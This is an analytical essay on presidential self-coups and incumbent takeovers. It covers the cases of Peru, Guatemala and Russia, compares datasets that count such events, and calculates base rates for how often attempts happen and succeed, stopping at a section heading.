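# Self-coups and incumbent takeovers: the comparative studies, the datasets and their use as base rates

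## What a self-coup is: the cases of Peru, Guatemala and Russia

On the night of 5 April 1992, Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru in 1990, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would reorganize the courts, the public prosecutor's office and the comptroller's office. The army backed him with tanks in the streets. This was a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a sudden illegal move by a sitting leader against other state institutions to gain power or stay in office.

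In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the sitting leader. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, count only forceful seizures of executive office by a dissident faction that substantially change the leadership. Fujimori was still president of Peru on 6 April, the day after his self-coup, so it falls outside their list. A self-coup also differs from executive aggrandizement, the gradual weakening of checks on an elected leader, often through individually legal steps. The boundary between the two depends on speed and legality, and is blurry. The political scientist Claude Welch wrote in 1970 that a coup is "a sharp, clear event, easy to date". Powell and Thyne (2011) thought this too optimistic even for ordinary coups.

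To estimate how likely a future self-coup is, with or without the help of advanced AI, a forecaster will look for a base rate, which is how often self-coups have happened in a defined class of past cases (the reference class). Political scientists usually count cases in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. To use invented numbers, 20 attempts in 4,000 country-years would give an attempt rate of 0.5 percent a year. The calculation needs both a list of attempts and a count of the country-years without one.

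In *Self-Coups*, an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, the political scientist Maxwell Cameron (1998) used a much shorter list: Peru in 1992, Guatemala in 1993 and Russia in 1993. He defined a self-coup as a president shutting down the legislature and the courts, setting aside the constitution and governing by decree until voters elect a new legislature and approve wider executive powers in a referendum. He argued that the harm depends on how one defines democracy. A self-coup is a temporary departure from democracy if the term means free elections, but if it means that rulers must publicly justify what they do and defend it against criticism, the damage lasts long after the next vote because the president has gained control of the bodies that could demand reasons.

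### Peru, April 1992

Fujimori's deadlock with Congress was milder than the usual explanation of his self-coup suggests. According to Mauceri (1997), in *Return of the caudillo*, Congress had passed almost all of his legislative agenda and granted him special legislative powers. Opposition hardened only in late 1991, when the former president Alan García began to rally it against Fujimori's market reforms. Mauceri calls the precise reasons for the self-coup unclear. Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, add that Fujimori had a private motive, because he had authorized a massacre in the Barrios Altos district of Lima a few months earlier, and he and his allies in the army could expect impunity if oversight were weaker. Kenney, in *Why the Self-Coup?*, asked whether Fujimori had planned the self-coup from the day he took office. He concluded that the evidence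 could not confirm this, although a rational president in that position could already have foreseen dissolving the chamber.

Members of Congress resisted. They voted to depose Fujimori and swore in his first vice president, Máximo San Román, but the army ignored him. Soldiers occupied newsrooms for about forty hours. The polling firm Apoyo reported that 71 percent of respondents supported the closing of Congress. That poll was published under military supervision and deserves some suspicion, but Cameron and Jaramillo also describe broad public approval. They explain that the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, seemed to be strangling the capital, and that few people denied the judiciary was corrupt. The capture of the insurgents' leader, Abimael Guzmán, some months later made the self-coup look like a good decision.

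The pressure on Fujimori came from abroad. The United States suspended aid, the International Monetary Fund paused debt talks, and several Latin American governments recalled their ambassadors. Fujimori had at first proposed to rule by decree with occasional plebiscites, but he now flew to a meeting of the Organization of American States (OAS) in the Bahamas and promised that an elected assembly would write a new constitution. Two weeks before the assembly election, the government uncovered a plot by retired and serving officers to remove him, so the army was less united than its deployment of tanks had suggested.

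Fujimori's movement won 44 of the assembly's 80 seats. Only 52 percent of voters approved the new constitution in October 1993. It allowed him a second consecutive term, which he won in 1995 with 64 percent of the vote. In 1997, Congress removed members of the constitutional tribunal who had objected to a third term. Fujimori lost power in 2000 during a bribery scandal and fled to Japan.

### Guatemala, May 1993

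Jorge Serrano Elías was in a weaker position. According to Bologna, in *Los autogolpes en America Latina*, he won the presidency in a run-off in January 1991 with 68 percent of the vote, but his party held 18 of 115 seats in Congress, and by 1993 his alliances there had collapsed. That May, students rioted, Serrano quarrelled with Congress over electricity prices, and peace talks with the guerrillas broke down. Martínez, in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, written within weeks of the events, reports that a group of citizens and politicians publicly accused him of corruption the day before the self-coup. Bologna thinks that Serrano also overestimated his popularity. The governing party had come first in municipal elections on 9 May, with 37.7 percent of the vote, but 70 percent of the electorate had stayed at home.

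On 25 May Serrano dissolved Congress by decree, dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, and suspended 46 articles of the constitution. He asked the electoral tribunal to call a constituent assembly within sixty days. Police surrounded the house of the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, who escaped over the roof and gave an interview that journalists smuggled past the censors. Amnesty International's *Guatemala* (1993), issued two days after the decree, lists the presidents of Congress and the Supreme Court among the other officials the authorities had apparently tried to arrest.

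The Constitutional Court met that same day and struck the decree down without waiting for a case to be brought. *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, by Larios Hernández, explains that the court then had to order the ministers of the interior and of defence to help carry out the ruling. The five members of the electoral tribunal unanimously refused to organize any vote until the constitution was back in force, so Serrano could not use an election to make himself respectable, as Fujimori had. Peru's government supported Serrano, but most other governments that took a position did not. On 29 May an OAS mission arrived, and its head told the generals that Guatemala would face sanctions unless it returned to full constitutional order. Soon afterwards the defence minister said the country must do so as soon as possible.

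Serrano was out of office by 1 June and later asked Panama for asylum. His vice president, Gustavo Espina, proclaimed himself president with the defence minister's support, but he could not raise a quorum in Congress, and the Constitutional Court also ruled him ineligible. On 5 June Congress elected de León Carpio president.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the failure of Serrano's self-coup in Guatemala. Larios Hernández, a legal adviser at the Constitutional Court, gives much of it to the Court. *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala*, an opinion piece published at the time in The Christian Science Monitor, credits Washington and the threat of sanctions. Bologna praises the judges but calls the OAS mission the determining factor. In Martínez's view, the army had offered Serrano only circumstantial support, and the generals would accept his success but decide what came next if he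 failed. She also doubts that many Guatemalans would have risked anything for a Congress they regarded as corrupt. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the Court gave the generals a legal ground for dropping Serrano and the OAS gave them a reason to use it.

### Russia, September and October 1993

Russia's president and parliament were in a real deadlock. The Soviet-era constitution made the legislature the centre of power, but in late 1991 the legislature had granted President Boris Yeltsin emergency powers for a year. The Carnegie Endowment's *1993* (2013), a twentieth-anniversary essay, treats the conflict that followed as structural and almost inevitable. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, by 1993 Yeltsin was habitually governing by decree, while an opposition led by his vice president,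 Alexander Rutskoy, and the parliament's chairman, Ruslan Khasbulatov, blocked most of his initiatives. Yeltsin tried to disband the parliament that spring and failed.

Yeltsin tried again on 21 September 1993 with Decree 1400, which dissolved the legislature and set dates for elections and a constitutional referendum. He had no authority to do this (Goncharenko, *Russia's 1993 crisis still shaping Kremlin*, 2018). The deputies voted to remove him, named Rutskoy acting president and barricaded themselves in the parliament building. The Constitutional Court had taken the legislature's side, according to a blog post, *20th Anniversary of a Game-Changing Constitutional Crisis* (2013). The army stayed neutral at first (Slovaronline, *Constitutional Crisis of 1993*). On 3 October, armed opponents of Yeltsin stormed the Moscow mayor's office and the Ostankino television station. The next day the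 army obeyed his order to shell and storm the parliament. The official death toll was 147, but some eyewitnesses spoke of far more.

Western governments backed Yeltsin throughout. He had told four Western ambassadors about the decree in advance. President Bill Clinton called to offer his full support as soon as Yeltsin announced it, and called again the day after the storming to congratulate him, without asking about the dead. In December, Russian voters barely approved a constitution that concentrated power in the presidency, and gave Yeltsin's party only 15 percent of the vote.

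The Carnegie essay calls Yeltsin's move a coup d'état without qualification. Hans-Henning Schröder, a German specialist on Russia whom Goncharenko interviewed, described a conflict between two constitutional bodies, both with an electoral mandate, and thought force was the clear option once Yeltsin's opponents had taken up arms. Decree 1400 came twelve days before anyone stormed the mayor's office, so his argument may excuse the tanks, but it is a much weaker defence of the decree.

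### Why similar acts ended differently

In the *Journal of Democracy*, Cameron stressed that in all three events an executive tried to subordinate the legislature and the courts and to escape public scrutiny. *Latin-American Autogolpes* (Cameron 1998), a companion article published the same year in *Third World Quarterly*, compares only Peru and Guatemala and examines the difference in their outcomes. Later authors usually quote its definition, which is close to the one in the *Journal of Democracy* article. In a self-coup, the president suspends the constitution, dissolves congress and rules by decree until new elections and a referendum are held.

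Cameron attributes the different outcomes, re-election for Peru's president and exile for Guatemala's, to the level of perceived threat. The conditions the two men shared cannot explain the difference. Both were outsiders who came to power in the elections of 1990 and 1991, ruled in a personal and dictatorial style, met opposition to austerity, and had tense relations with the legislature and the judges. But Peru had the Shining Path, while the Guatemalan army had all but defeated its rebels. On Cameron's account, the greater sense of danger made the Peruvian public more willing to accept the self-coup, held the armed forces together and softened the foreign response. The Peruvian authorities also deliberately exaggerated the danger, which helped them justify wider powers and led to more abuses afterwards. In Guatemala, the failed self-coup left democracy and the rule of law stronger than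 before.

This seems right, but a comparison of two countries is weak evidence. The two presidents were not closely matched. Bologna objects that Serrano had been active in politics since his youth and was not an anti-politician like Fujimori. Guatemala's self-coup also came after Peru's. Fujimori had placated the OAS by promising an elected assembly. Serrano offered an assembly on the first day, but the OAS rejected the offer, and its secretary general told the generals that this was not going to be a second Fujimori. Foreign governments may have seen less danger in Guatemala, as Cameron's theory implies, or they may simply have learned from Peru, and two cases are too few to separate those explanations.

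The Russian case adds a little to the comparison. Yeltsin told Clinton that the parliament had "become communist", and Western governments, which feared just that, forgave him a great deal. The foreign part of Cameron's mechanism therefore fits Russia well. Russia's Constitutional Court opposed the president and he won anyway, which is a reason not to give Guatemala's judges too much credit for the outcome there. In all three countries, the side the army finally chose won. This pattern is less informative than it looks, because the generals were reacting to the public mood, the courts and foreign governments, and in Guatemala and Russia they waited before committing themselves.

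Two decades later Cameron returned to Fujimori's method in work with Jaramillo. They argue that a president can win popular support, the army's backing and later ratification by voters, but cannot hide that he broke the constitution. They call this "indisputable unconstitutionality" the core problem of the self-coup, and think it limited the number of imitators. They describe a safer method that Hugo Chávez developed in Venezuela. Chávez, who had led a failed military coup in 1992, ran for president in 1998 openly promising to replace the constitution. He won, held a referendum in 1999, and took an overwhelming majority in the assembly that drafted the new text. Power ended up in the president's hands much as it had in Peru, but there was no single night on which anyone could say the law had been broken. If ambitious leaders have switched to Chávez's method, the number of self-coups could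 fall without reducing the danger people care about.

### What three chosen cases can and cannot show

Close study of a few events is good for finding mechanisms. It picks up details that a dataset would have missed, such as the electoral tribunal's refusal to hold Serrano's vote and Fujimori's improvised concession in the Bahamas. The cases also suggest conditions to look for elsewhere, such as a divided army or a threat that the public believes in.

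These three cases can't show how often self-coups happen, because Cameron picked countries where a president had attempted one. That leaves out countries where no president did, including some where an attempt seemed just as likely. President Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela faced riots over austerity, two military coup attempts in 1992 and a corruption scandal that ended in his impeachment, but he never closed Congress. An account of why presidents attempt self-coups ought to explain why Pérez didn't as well as why Serrano did, and a base rate has to include Venezuela's years without an attempt in the denominator.

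Two successes in three cases cannot be treated as a success rate, because the cases are too few and are not independent. Martínez reports that Fujimori's example inspired Serrano, and Cameron and Jaramillo call the Peruvian self-coup a template for both of the others. The definition also draws on Peru. It ends with a referendum and new elections, which Fujimori conceded only under foreign pressure and Serrano never managed to hold. Applied strictly, it would exclude most failures and make self-coups look more successful than they are. Researchers who later built global datasets had to write broader rules, and they disagree even on how to code Peru in 1992.

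## The datasets and what each one counts

Four research projects have counted how often sitting leaders seized extra power or time in office, and their totals run from 46 to 495. Most of the gap comes from different rules about what to count. The researchers also disagree about some facts, including where and when self-coups took place.

### Four lists

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) has the longest list and the widest definition. It counts any event in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the formal or informal constraints on his or her power. The leader may be a president or a dictator, and the change may happen overnight or over several years. Baturo and Tolstrup chose a broad definition because they thought specialists on democracy, who studied elected leaders undermining their own institutions, and specialists on dictatorship, who studied how one person comes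 to dominate a regime, were looking at closely related things. Leaders close parliaments and evade term limits in both democracies and dictatorships, and a country can change from one to the other during a slow takeover, as Venezuela did under Chávez. Their recent examples are Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China.

They built the list by merging 11 existing datasets and adding their own research. It contains 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, or nearly 1.8 events per leader. Because a takeover can be gradual, they estimate the year it began and how long it lasted. In Chile, for example, a military regime seized power in 1973. *Personalism and Executive Takeovers*, their earlier paper, describes that regime as acquiring the marks of General Augusto Pinochet's personal rule from 1978, a change that can't be given an exact date.

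*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) treats self-coups as events with a date. It defines a self-coup as a rapid move by a sitting leader to "overthrow" his or her own government and illegitimately keep or extend power. The move must be sudden and illegal, and the incumbent must take a direct part in it. Goldsmith started from eight datasets, added original coding, and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, recording the perpetrator, target, method and "flashpoint" date of each. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet the criteria. These borderline events make up 38% of the combined 237, so a slightly looser reading of "sudden" or "illegal" could raise the total considerably.

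John Chin and Joe Wright had counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 when Asia Times republished their article in December 2024. The count came from three years of work with undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and included South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, which he had just been forced to lift within hours. They define a self-coup as illegal action that the incumbent takes or sponsors against other people in the regime, such as judges or legislators, in order to stay longer or gain power. As with any coup, the action must be concrete and observable. They gave no matching total for dictators. They called the dataset forthcoming, and it does not appear to have been publicly released by late 2026, so outsiders cannot yet check the individual cases.

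The last of the four lists comes from a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Qi's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024). It counts autocoups, defined as extensions of a leader's tenure beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. It excludes leaders who gain power but no extra time in office. Qi uses "extra-constitutional" loosely, to include formally legal changes that defeat the purpose of a term limit, particularly where the incumbent is the main beneficiary.

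Qi used two databases of national leaders, Archigos and the Political Leaders' Affiliation Database, to identify who really ruled each country, and compared them with Baturo and Tolstrup's list and with news reports. The resulting list has 83 autocoups in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023. If a leader tried more than once, Qi recorded the details together in a notes field. An event-based list could count François Duvalier of Haiti twice, because he changed the constitution in 1961 to allow his own re-election and declared himself president for life in 1964.

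| Dataset | What it counts | Years | Sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Any significant reduction, sudden or gradual, in the constraints on a ruling executive | 1918–2019 | 11 datasets plus original coding | 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries |
| Goldsmith | Sudden, illegal moves by a sitting leader to keep or extend power | 1950–2022 | 8 datasets plus original coding | 147 events, plus 90 candidates that missed the criteria |
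| Chin and Wright | Illegal action by a democratically elected incumbent against others in the regime | 1945–December 2024 | Original research over three years | 46 events |
| Qi | Extensions of tenure beyond the original limit | 1945–2023 | Baturo and Tolstrup's list, two databases of leaders, news reports | 83 autocoups in 63 countries |

### Why the totals differ

Part of the gap exists because Baturo and Tolstrup's data start 32 years before Goldsmith's and include the collapse of many European democracies between the wars. But the treatment of term limits matters more for anyone who wants to use these numbers.

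Chin and Wright leave out an extension of term limits if the legislature passed it and the courts approved it. Their example is Bolivia in 2017, where President Evo Morales won the right to run again. They accept that this may have damaged democracy, but they do not call it a coup because the procedure was constitutional. Qi, by contrast, lists pressure on legislatures or courts to reinterpret term limits among the methods of an autocoup. Enabling re-election is the largest category in Qi's thesis, with 37 of the 83 cases, and removing term limits adds another 10. Together these make up more than half of Qi's list, and Chin and Wright would exclude any of them that the legislature and the courts approved. Relatively few of the self-coups on Chin and Wright's own list involve term limits.

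Qi's list includes Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who secured the right to a second term, served it and left. Putting him in the same category as presidents who send tanks to parliament stretches the word "coup" a long way. Chin and Wright's rule can be too narrow, because it relies on the courts being independent. If a president fills the constitutional court with allies and gets its permission, the event isn't counted. If Cameron and Jaramillo are right that ambitious leaders have learned from Chávez to avoid an obvious breach of the law, Chin and Wright's list will leave out the most skilful of them.

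Qi's use of the older dataset gives a rough measure of how often leaders gain power without trying to stay in office longer. Of 279 "cases" in Baturo and Tolstrup, Qi kept 50 and dropped 229 because the leader had consolidated power without trying to extend his or her tenure. Qi then added 33 new autocoups. The figure of 279 matches Baturo and Tolstrup's count of leaders, not their 495 events, so Qi seems to have compared the lists leader by leader. If so, about four in five of the leaders who loosened the constraints on their power did not try to outstay their term.

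This counts against one of Qi's arguments for the definition. Qi reasonably argues that an ordinary coup shortens a leader's tenure, so its mirror image should lengthen it, and that extra time is easier to measure than extra power. But Qi also argues that it would be illogical for leaders to gather power unless they meant to stay on, since they would only be strengthening their successors. If that were so, the 229 dropped cases should be rare exceptions. Some of those leaders were presumably dictators with no fixed term to overrun. Others may have wanted power for the term they already had, as Yeltsin did when the parliament was blocking his programme.

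Cameron's 1998 definition, which requires the president to suspend the constitution, would produce a much shorter list than any of these. Chin and Wright report that about one in five self-coup leaders suspends or annuls the constitution, so the definition would keep about nine of their 46 events. They also report that only a quarter of the attempts in democracies involve an emergency declaration like Yoon's. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections are much more common.

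### The same event under different rules

Fujimori's closure of Congress in April 1992 is the standard example of a self-coup, and Qi's own introduction calls it "the 1992 autocoup in Peru". In the dataset, however, Qi dates the autocoup to the 1993 constitution, which allowed Fujimori's re-election. If that constitution had limited him to one term, the case would have fallen outside Qi's category. Goldsmith's definition, and Chin and Wright's, would instead date the self-coup to the night of 5 April 1992.

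Dating a self-coup a year earlier or later hardly affects a global total, but it can change the apparent causes. In Peru, the leader of the Shining Path was still free when Fujimori closed Congress in April 1992, but was in prison by October 1993, when voters approved the new constitution. A researcher testing whether insurgencies make self-coups more likely would therefore link Fujimori's takeover to quite different conditions depending on which date the dataset used.

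Several lists also include the attempt to overturn the 2020 presidential election in the United States, though not always as the same event. Chin and Wright count President Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence. Qi classes Trump among incumbents who reject an unfavourable election result, a category with three cases in the thesis's table and four in the accompanying text. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois that keeps a global register of coups, coded the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

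The Cline Center's coding also changed as evidence came in. Its researchers first classified the storming as an attempted dissident coup, which is one started by a small group of discontented people, often from outside the government. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) explains that the Center kept that label and added a second, attempted auto-coup (its term for a self-coup), after investigations by Congress and others produced credible evidence of Trump's active involvement. The Center's director, Scott Althaus, told the university's Illinois News Bureau in an interview about the second label that his team had reviewed far more information on this event than on any other coup it had studied. That gives more reason to trust the coding of the American case than of the others, since few events from the 1950s or 1960s will ever get a congressional inquiry, and the leader's personal role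 is often the hardest thing to establish.

### Where the figure of 148 comes from

Many readers will first see the figure in Wikipedia's *Self-coup* entry, which gives an estimated 148 attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The entry cites a Washington Post news story by David Nakamura from 5 January 2021. Goldsmith later counted 147, but the closeness of the two figures does not establish that they are independent counts.

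These counts may not measure the same thing. Wikipedia's entry gives no list of its 148 events and no rule for coding them. In March 2022, it defined a self-coup as the act of a leader who had come to power legally, then dissolved or disabled the legislature and unlawfully assumed extraordinary powers. Taken literally, that excludes every dictator who first seized power in a coup, which is odd given the figure of 110 attempts in autocracies. The definition now covers any political leader who uses illegal means to stay in office or vastly increase their power. The figure of 148 did not change when the definition did, so neither version can be relied on as the rule behind it.

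The periods differ too. The count of 148 stops at the beginning of 2021, before President Kais Saied dismissed Tunisia's parliament that July and before President Pedro Castillo's failed attempt in Peru in December 2022. Goldsmith's period includes both dates but leaves out 1946 to 1949. The totals can be nearly the same by accident, and only an event-by-event comparison would show whether the two lists contain the same events. The 148 also cannot come from Chin and Wright's finished dataset, because they compiled it in the three years before December 2024.

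### Self-coups in the datasets of ordinary coups

Most of the established coup datasets, which are older and more widely used, leave out self-coups. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a pool of 2,141 potential coups between 1950 and 2006, then searched news archives to check the doubtful ones. They removed 52 events, which scholars commonly call self-coups, because "the efforts came from the leader himself". One example is Khaled el-Azm, who legally became prime minister of Syria in 1962 and then tried to take powers the constitution did not give him. The 52 events are only the self-coups that happened to be included in datasets of other events, so they should not be treated as a count of self-coups. Only one of the 14 datasets, which covered 19 countries, explicitly named the executive as a possible perpetrator.

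Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, include a yearly indicator for "auto-coups" but place it among events they do not consider coups. It covers cases in which a ruling executive subverts the constitutional order and imposes an autocratic regime. On a strict reading, a failed attempt like Serrano's would not qualify, so the indicator is a poor basis for a success rate. Some failures are recorded under other headings. In 2014 President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso pushed for a vote to remove term limits, then resigned after protesters stormed the National Assembly. Marshall and Marshall list this as a resignation due to poor performance or loss of authority, though it fits Qi's idea of a failed autocoup quite well.

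Colpus, the dataset that Chin and Wright published with David Carter in 2021, classifies coups by whether the plotters changed the whole regime or only reshuffled its leadership. Chin and Wright's count of self-coups comes from the separate, forthcoming dataset.

The Cline Center's dataset is the main exception. It defines coups to include organized efforts to displace the highest authority of any branch of government, so an attack on a legislature can qualify even when the president leads it. Version 2.2.2, released on 17 February 2026, contains 1,161 events since 1945. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* page lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. An event can be assigned more than one type, so adding up the counts for each type would count some events twice.

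The most recent published count of auto-coups in the dataset predates the 2026 version. In the Illinois News Bureau interview, Althaus gave 40 out of the 975 events then recorded. The dataset has since grown by 186 events. Fewer than half of these came from the Cline Center's annual reviews and updates, while 66 came from re-examining events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from Colpus. Powell and Thyne's discards included their 52 self-coups, so the 2026 version may well contain more than 40 auto-coups.

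The Cline Center's 40, Chin and Wright's 46 and Powell and Thyne's 52 are also close together but count different things. The 40 covers both democracies and autocracies, the 46 covers only democratically elected leaders, and the 52 consists of the cases left over from cleaning a list of ordinary coups.

All of these datasets depend on researchers reading about events and classifying them, which is slow. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes software that Laura Mayoral and her co-authors built to automate part of this work. The software compares the meaning of newspaper headlines with sample headlines for each kind of event, including coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on the judiciary. It then combines the results by country and month, and people check the events it finds. Comparing meanings works better than searching for fixed keywords,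 particularly for attacks on courts, which journalists describe in many ways. The database covers more than 170 countries. Mayoral's team trained the model on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested it on later news up to October 2025.

This could shorten the delay between an event and its appearance in a dataset, but it doesn't settle the arguments about definitions, because someone still has to choose the sample headlines. For example, Fujimori attacked Congress and the courts in a single night, and a system with separate categories for coups and attacks on the judiciary could record that as one event or two.

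## How often self-coups are attempted and how often they succeed

Since the Second World War, elected leaders have attempted a self-coup about once in every 115 years of democratic government. The attempts are the 46 on Chin and Wright's list. For the years, Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, counted 5,303 democratic country-years since 1950. (Zhu Qi also wrote the Essex thesis on autocoups, so Zhu and Qi are one person.)

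### The attempt rate

Dividing 46 attempts by 5,303 democracy-years gives a rate of 0.87 percent a year. Forecasters usually want the risk over a longer period. If the annual rate r is constant, a democracy has a (1 − r)^30 chance of going 30 years without an attempt, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^30, or 23 percent. Because 46 is a small number of events, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from 0.64 to 1.16 percent a year, or from 17 to 29 percent over 30 years.

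The two sources probably define democracy in similar ways, because Zhu used a regime classification that Wright helped to create. Their periods match less well, since Chin and Wright count from 1945 to December 2024, while Zhu starts in 1950 and gives no end year. If the years missing from Zhu's count added 500 democratic country-years, the rate would fall to 0.79 percent. But Qi's thesis has only 4,010 democratic country-years between 1945 and 2018, probably because its statistical model required economic data that some countries lack. Using that total as the denominator would raise the rate to 1.15 percent. Any rate from 0.8 to 1.2 percent a year is defensible.

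The recent rate is higher. In their Asia Times article, Chin and Wright place a third of the attempts, or about 15, in the decade before December 2024. They don't say how many democracies there were in that decade, but assuming 100 each year, the rate is 1.5 percent a year and 36 percent over 30 years, with a confidence interval of 22 to 53 percent for the 30-year figure. Assuming 80 democracies raises the annual rate to 1.9 percent. The decade was the worst since the Second World War, and the highest of several noisy numbers is usually high partly by chance, so it would be a mistake to treat this rate as the new normal.

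Chin and Wright suspect that self-coups have become more common because democracies punish coup leaders less than they used to and because politics has become more personal, but they say this needs more research. Qi also finds that the odds of an autocoup were 55 percent lower during the Cold War than after it. Qi points out that many African countries adopted term limits in the 1990s, so leaders there had more limits to break, and overall turnover of leaders increased. More attempts therefore don't necessarily mean that the typical president has become less law-abiding.

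The rate is somewhat higher when dictatorships are included. Dividing Goldsmith's 147 self-coups by Zhu's 11,365 country-years for all types of regime gives 1.3 percent a year. Ordinary coup attempts were more than three times as common, at 491, or 4.3 percent a year.

### Which governments are at risk

The 30-year formula assumes that every democracy runs the same risk. If half of them had no risk and the other half had twice the average, the average chance over 30 years would be 20 percent instead of 23, and that 20 percent would describe no actual country. The differences between types of government are in fact much larger than that. These are Qi's counts of autocoup attempts between 1945 and 2018, with the rates worked out from them:

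| Type of government | Attempts | Country-years | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist dictatorship (one person controls the army, policy and succession) | 26 | 1,308 | 2.0 |
| Presidential democracy | 27 | 1,642 | 1.6 |
| Dominant-party dictatorship | 19 | 2,312 | 0.8 |
| Military dictatorship | 2 | 630 | 0.3 |
| Parliamentary democracy | 1 | 2,368 | 0.04 |
| Other, including transitional governments | 3 | 1,174 | 0.3 |

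Presidential democracies had nearly forty times the rate of parliamentary ones. Qi explains that voters elect presidents directly and that presidents usually command the armed forces, whereas a parliament can dismiss a prime minister with a vote of no confidence. This explanation is plausible, but Qi's focus on extra time in office exaggerates the gap. Most prime ministers have no term limit to break, and one who shut down the courts during a lawful term would not appear in the table. Prime ministers do attempt self-coups, as Khaled el-Azm did in Syria.

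Qi's statistical model puts the annual risk for presidential democracies at 4.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in the raw counts. The model's estimate is probably higher because it holds every other variable, including the level of democracy, at its average across all countries. It therefore describes a presidential democracy that is only about as democratic as the average country, dictatorships included. For a typical presidential democracy, 1.6 percent is the better starting point.

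The rate also depends on whether one counts years or leaders. A president mostly has reason to attack a term limit when the last permitted term is running out. If every president served two four-year terms, this would happen once every eight years. The 1,642 country-years would then contain about 205 presidents who faced the decision, and 27 attempts would give a rate of 13 percent. With single five-year terms, there would be about 328 such presidents and a rate of 8 percent. Many real presidents lose an election or leave early, so fewer would face the decision and the true rate is probably higher. For a particular president in a final term, a forecaster should therefore start from about one in ten rather than the annual rate. This estimate doesn't apply to Chin and Wright's list, where few attempts involve term limits.

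Income is a weaker predictor. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and finds that regimes broke down more often in countries that were poor, growing slowly, or partly democratic and partly autocratic. Poverty was strongly linked to breakdowns caused by popular uprisings. A middling level of democracy clearly predicted coups and incumbent-guided transitions, which include both self-coups and liberalization by dictators. In Qi's model, income has no significant link to autocoups, but each extra point on the 21-point Polity scale of democracy lowers the odds of one by 9 percent. Because the model fits a single downward trend, it could not have detected a higher risk in the middle of the scale.

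Chin and Wright argue that long-established democracies accumulate "democratic capital", civic and social assets that make a self-coup unlikely. Their list of attempts includes the United States after the 2020 election and South Korea in 2024, after decades of democratic rule. Both attempts failed, so a democracy's age may reduce the success rate of attempts more than their frequency, but two cases can't establish that.

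Some classes of country may have had no successful self-coups. Dividing zero by the number of country-years gives a risk of zero, which is not a useful forecast. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. If the true annual risk is p, the chance of seeing no successes in N country-years is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, so any risk above 3/N would have produced at least one success with a probability of at least 95 percent. In an invented class of 25 rich, old democracies, each observed for 50 years without a successful self-coup, N is 1,250 and the upper bound is 0.24 percent a year. That record therefore doesn't rule out a risk of about 7 percent over 30 years. The bound also assumes that the researcher defined the class before looking at the outcomes. Narrowing the definition until it excludes every success makes the bound too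 low.

### How often attempts succeed

More than four in five of Chin and Wright's 46 self-coups succeeded. They don't publish the exact number, but 38 successes would be 83 percent, with a confidence interval of 69 to 91 percent. In Qi's thesis, 64 of 83 autocoups succeeded, or 77 percent, with an interval of 67 to 85. Zhu's paper gives 245 successes in 491 ordinary coups, or 50 percent, with an interval of 45 to 54. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in success rates between self-coups and ordinary coups.

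Qi breaks the autocoups down by method:

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| One-time extension | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
| Moving power to a new office | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing to accept election defeat | 3 | 0 |
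| Installing a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 |

Five methods succeeded in all of their combined 28 attempts. Qi observes that these are among the most flagrant violations on the list, and infers that only leaders who already control the army, the courts and the legislature dare to try them. That is probably part of the explanation, but several of these methods are also recorded only when they succeed. A leader who sounds out his allies about installing a figurehead and then gives up leaves little trace. All ten attempts listed under removing term limits succeeded, so Qi must have put Compaoré's failed attempt to remove them in Burkina Faso under another method or left it out.

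The thesis also contradicts itself. The table lists three refusals to accept defeat, none of them successful, but the text counts four, one of them successful. The text says President Sukarno of Indonesia failed to make himself president for life in 1963, yet the table shows no failures for that method. These discrepancies hardly affect the overall rate of 77 percent, but the rates for individual methods rest on so few cases that recoding one event can change them greatly. Zero successes in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent.

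Success also means different things for different kinds of coup. Powell and Thyne count an ordinary coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By that test, Serrano's self-coup in Guatemala, which collapsed after about a week, would be a borderline case, though everyone regards it as a failure. Qi sets no minimum period and combines repeated attempts by the same leader into one entry, which can count as a single success even if a later attempt failed. President Carlos Menem of Argentina, for example, won the right to a second term, but in 1999 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his bid for a third. Success also doesn't guarantee a long career. Qi found no significant difference in how long leaders lasted after autocoups and after ordinary coups, leaving out tenures shorter than 180 days.

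### Leaders choose when to try

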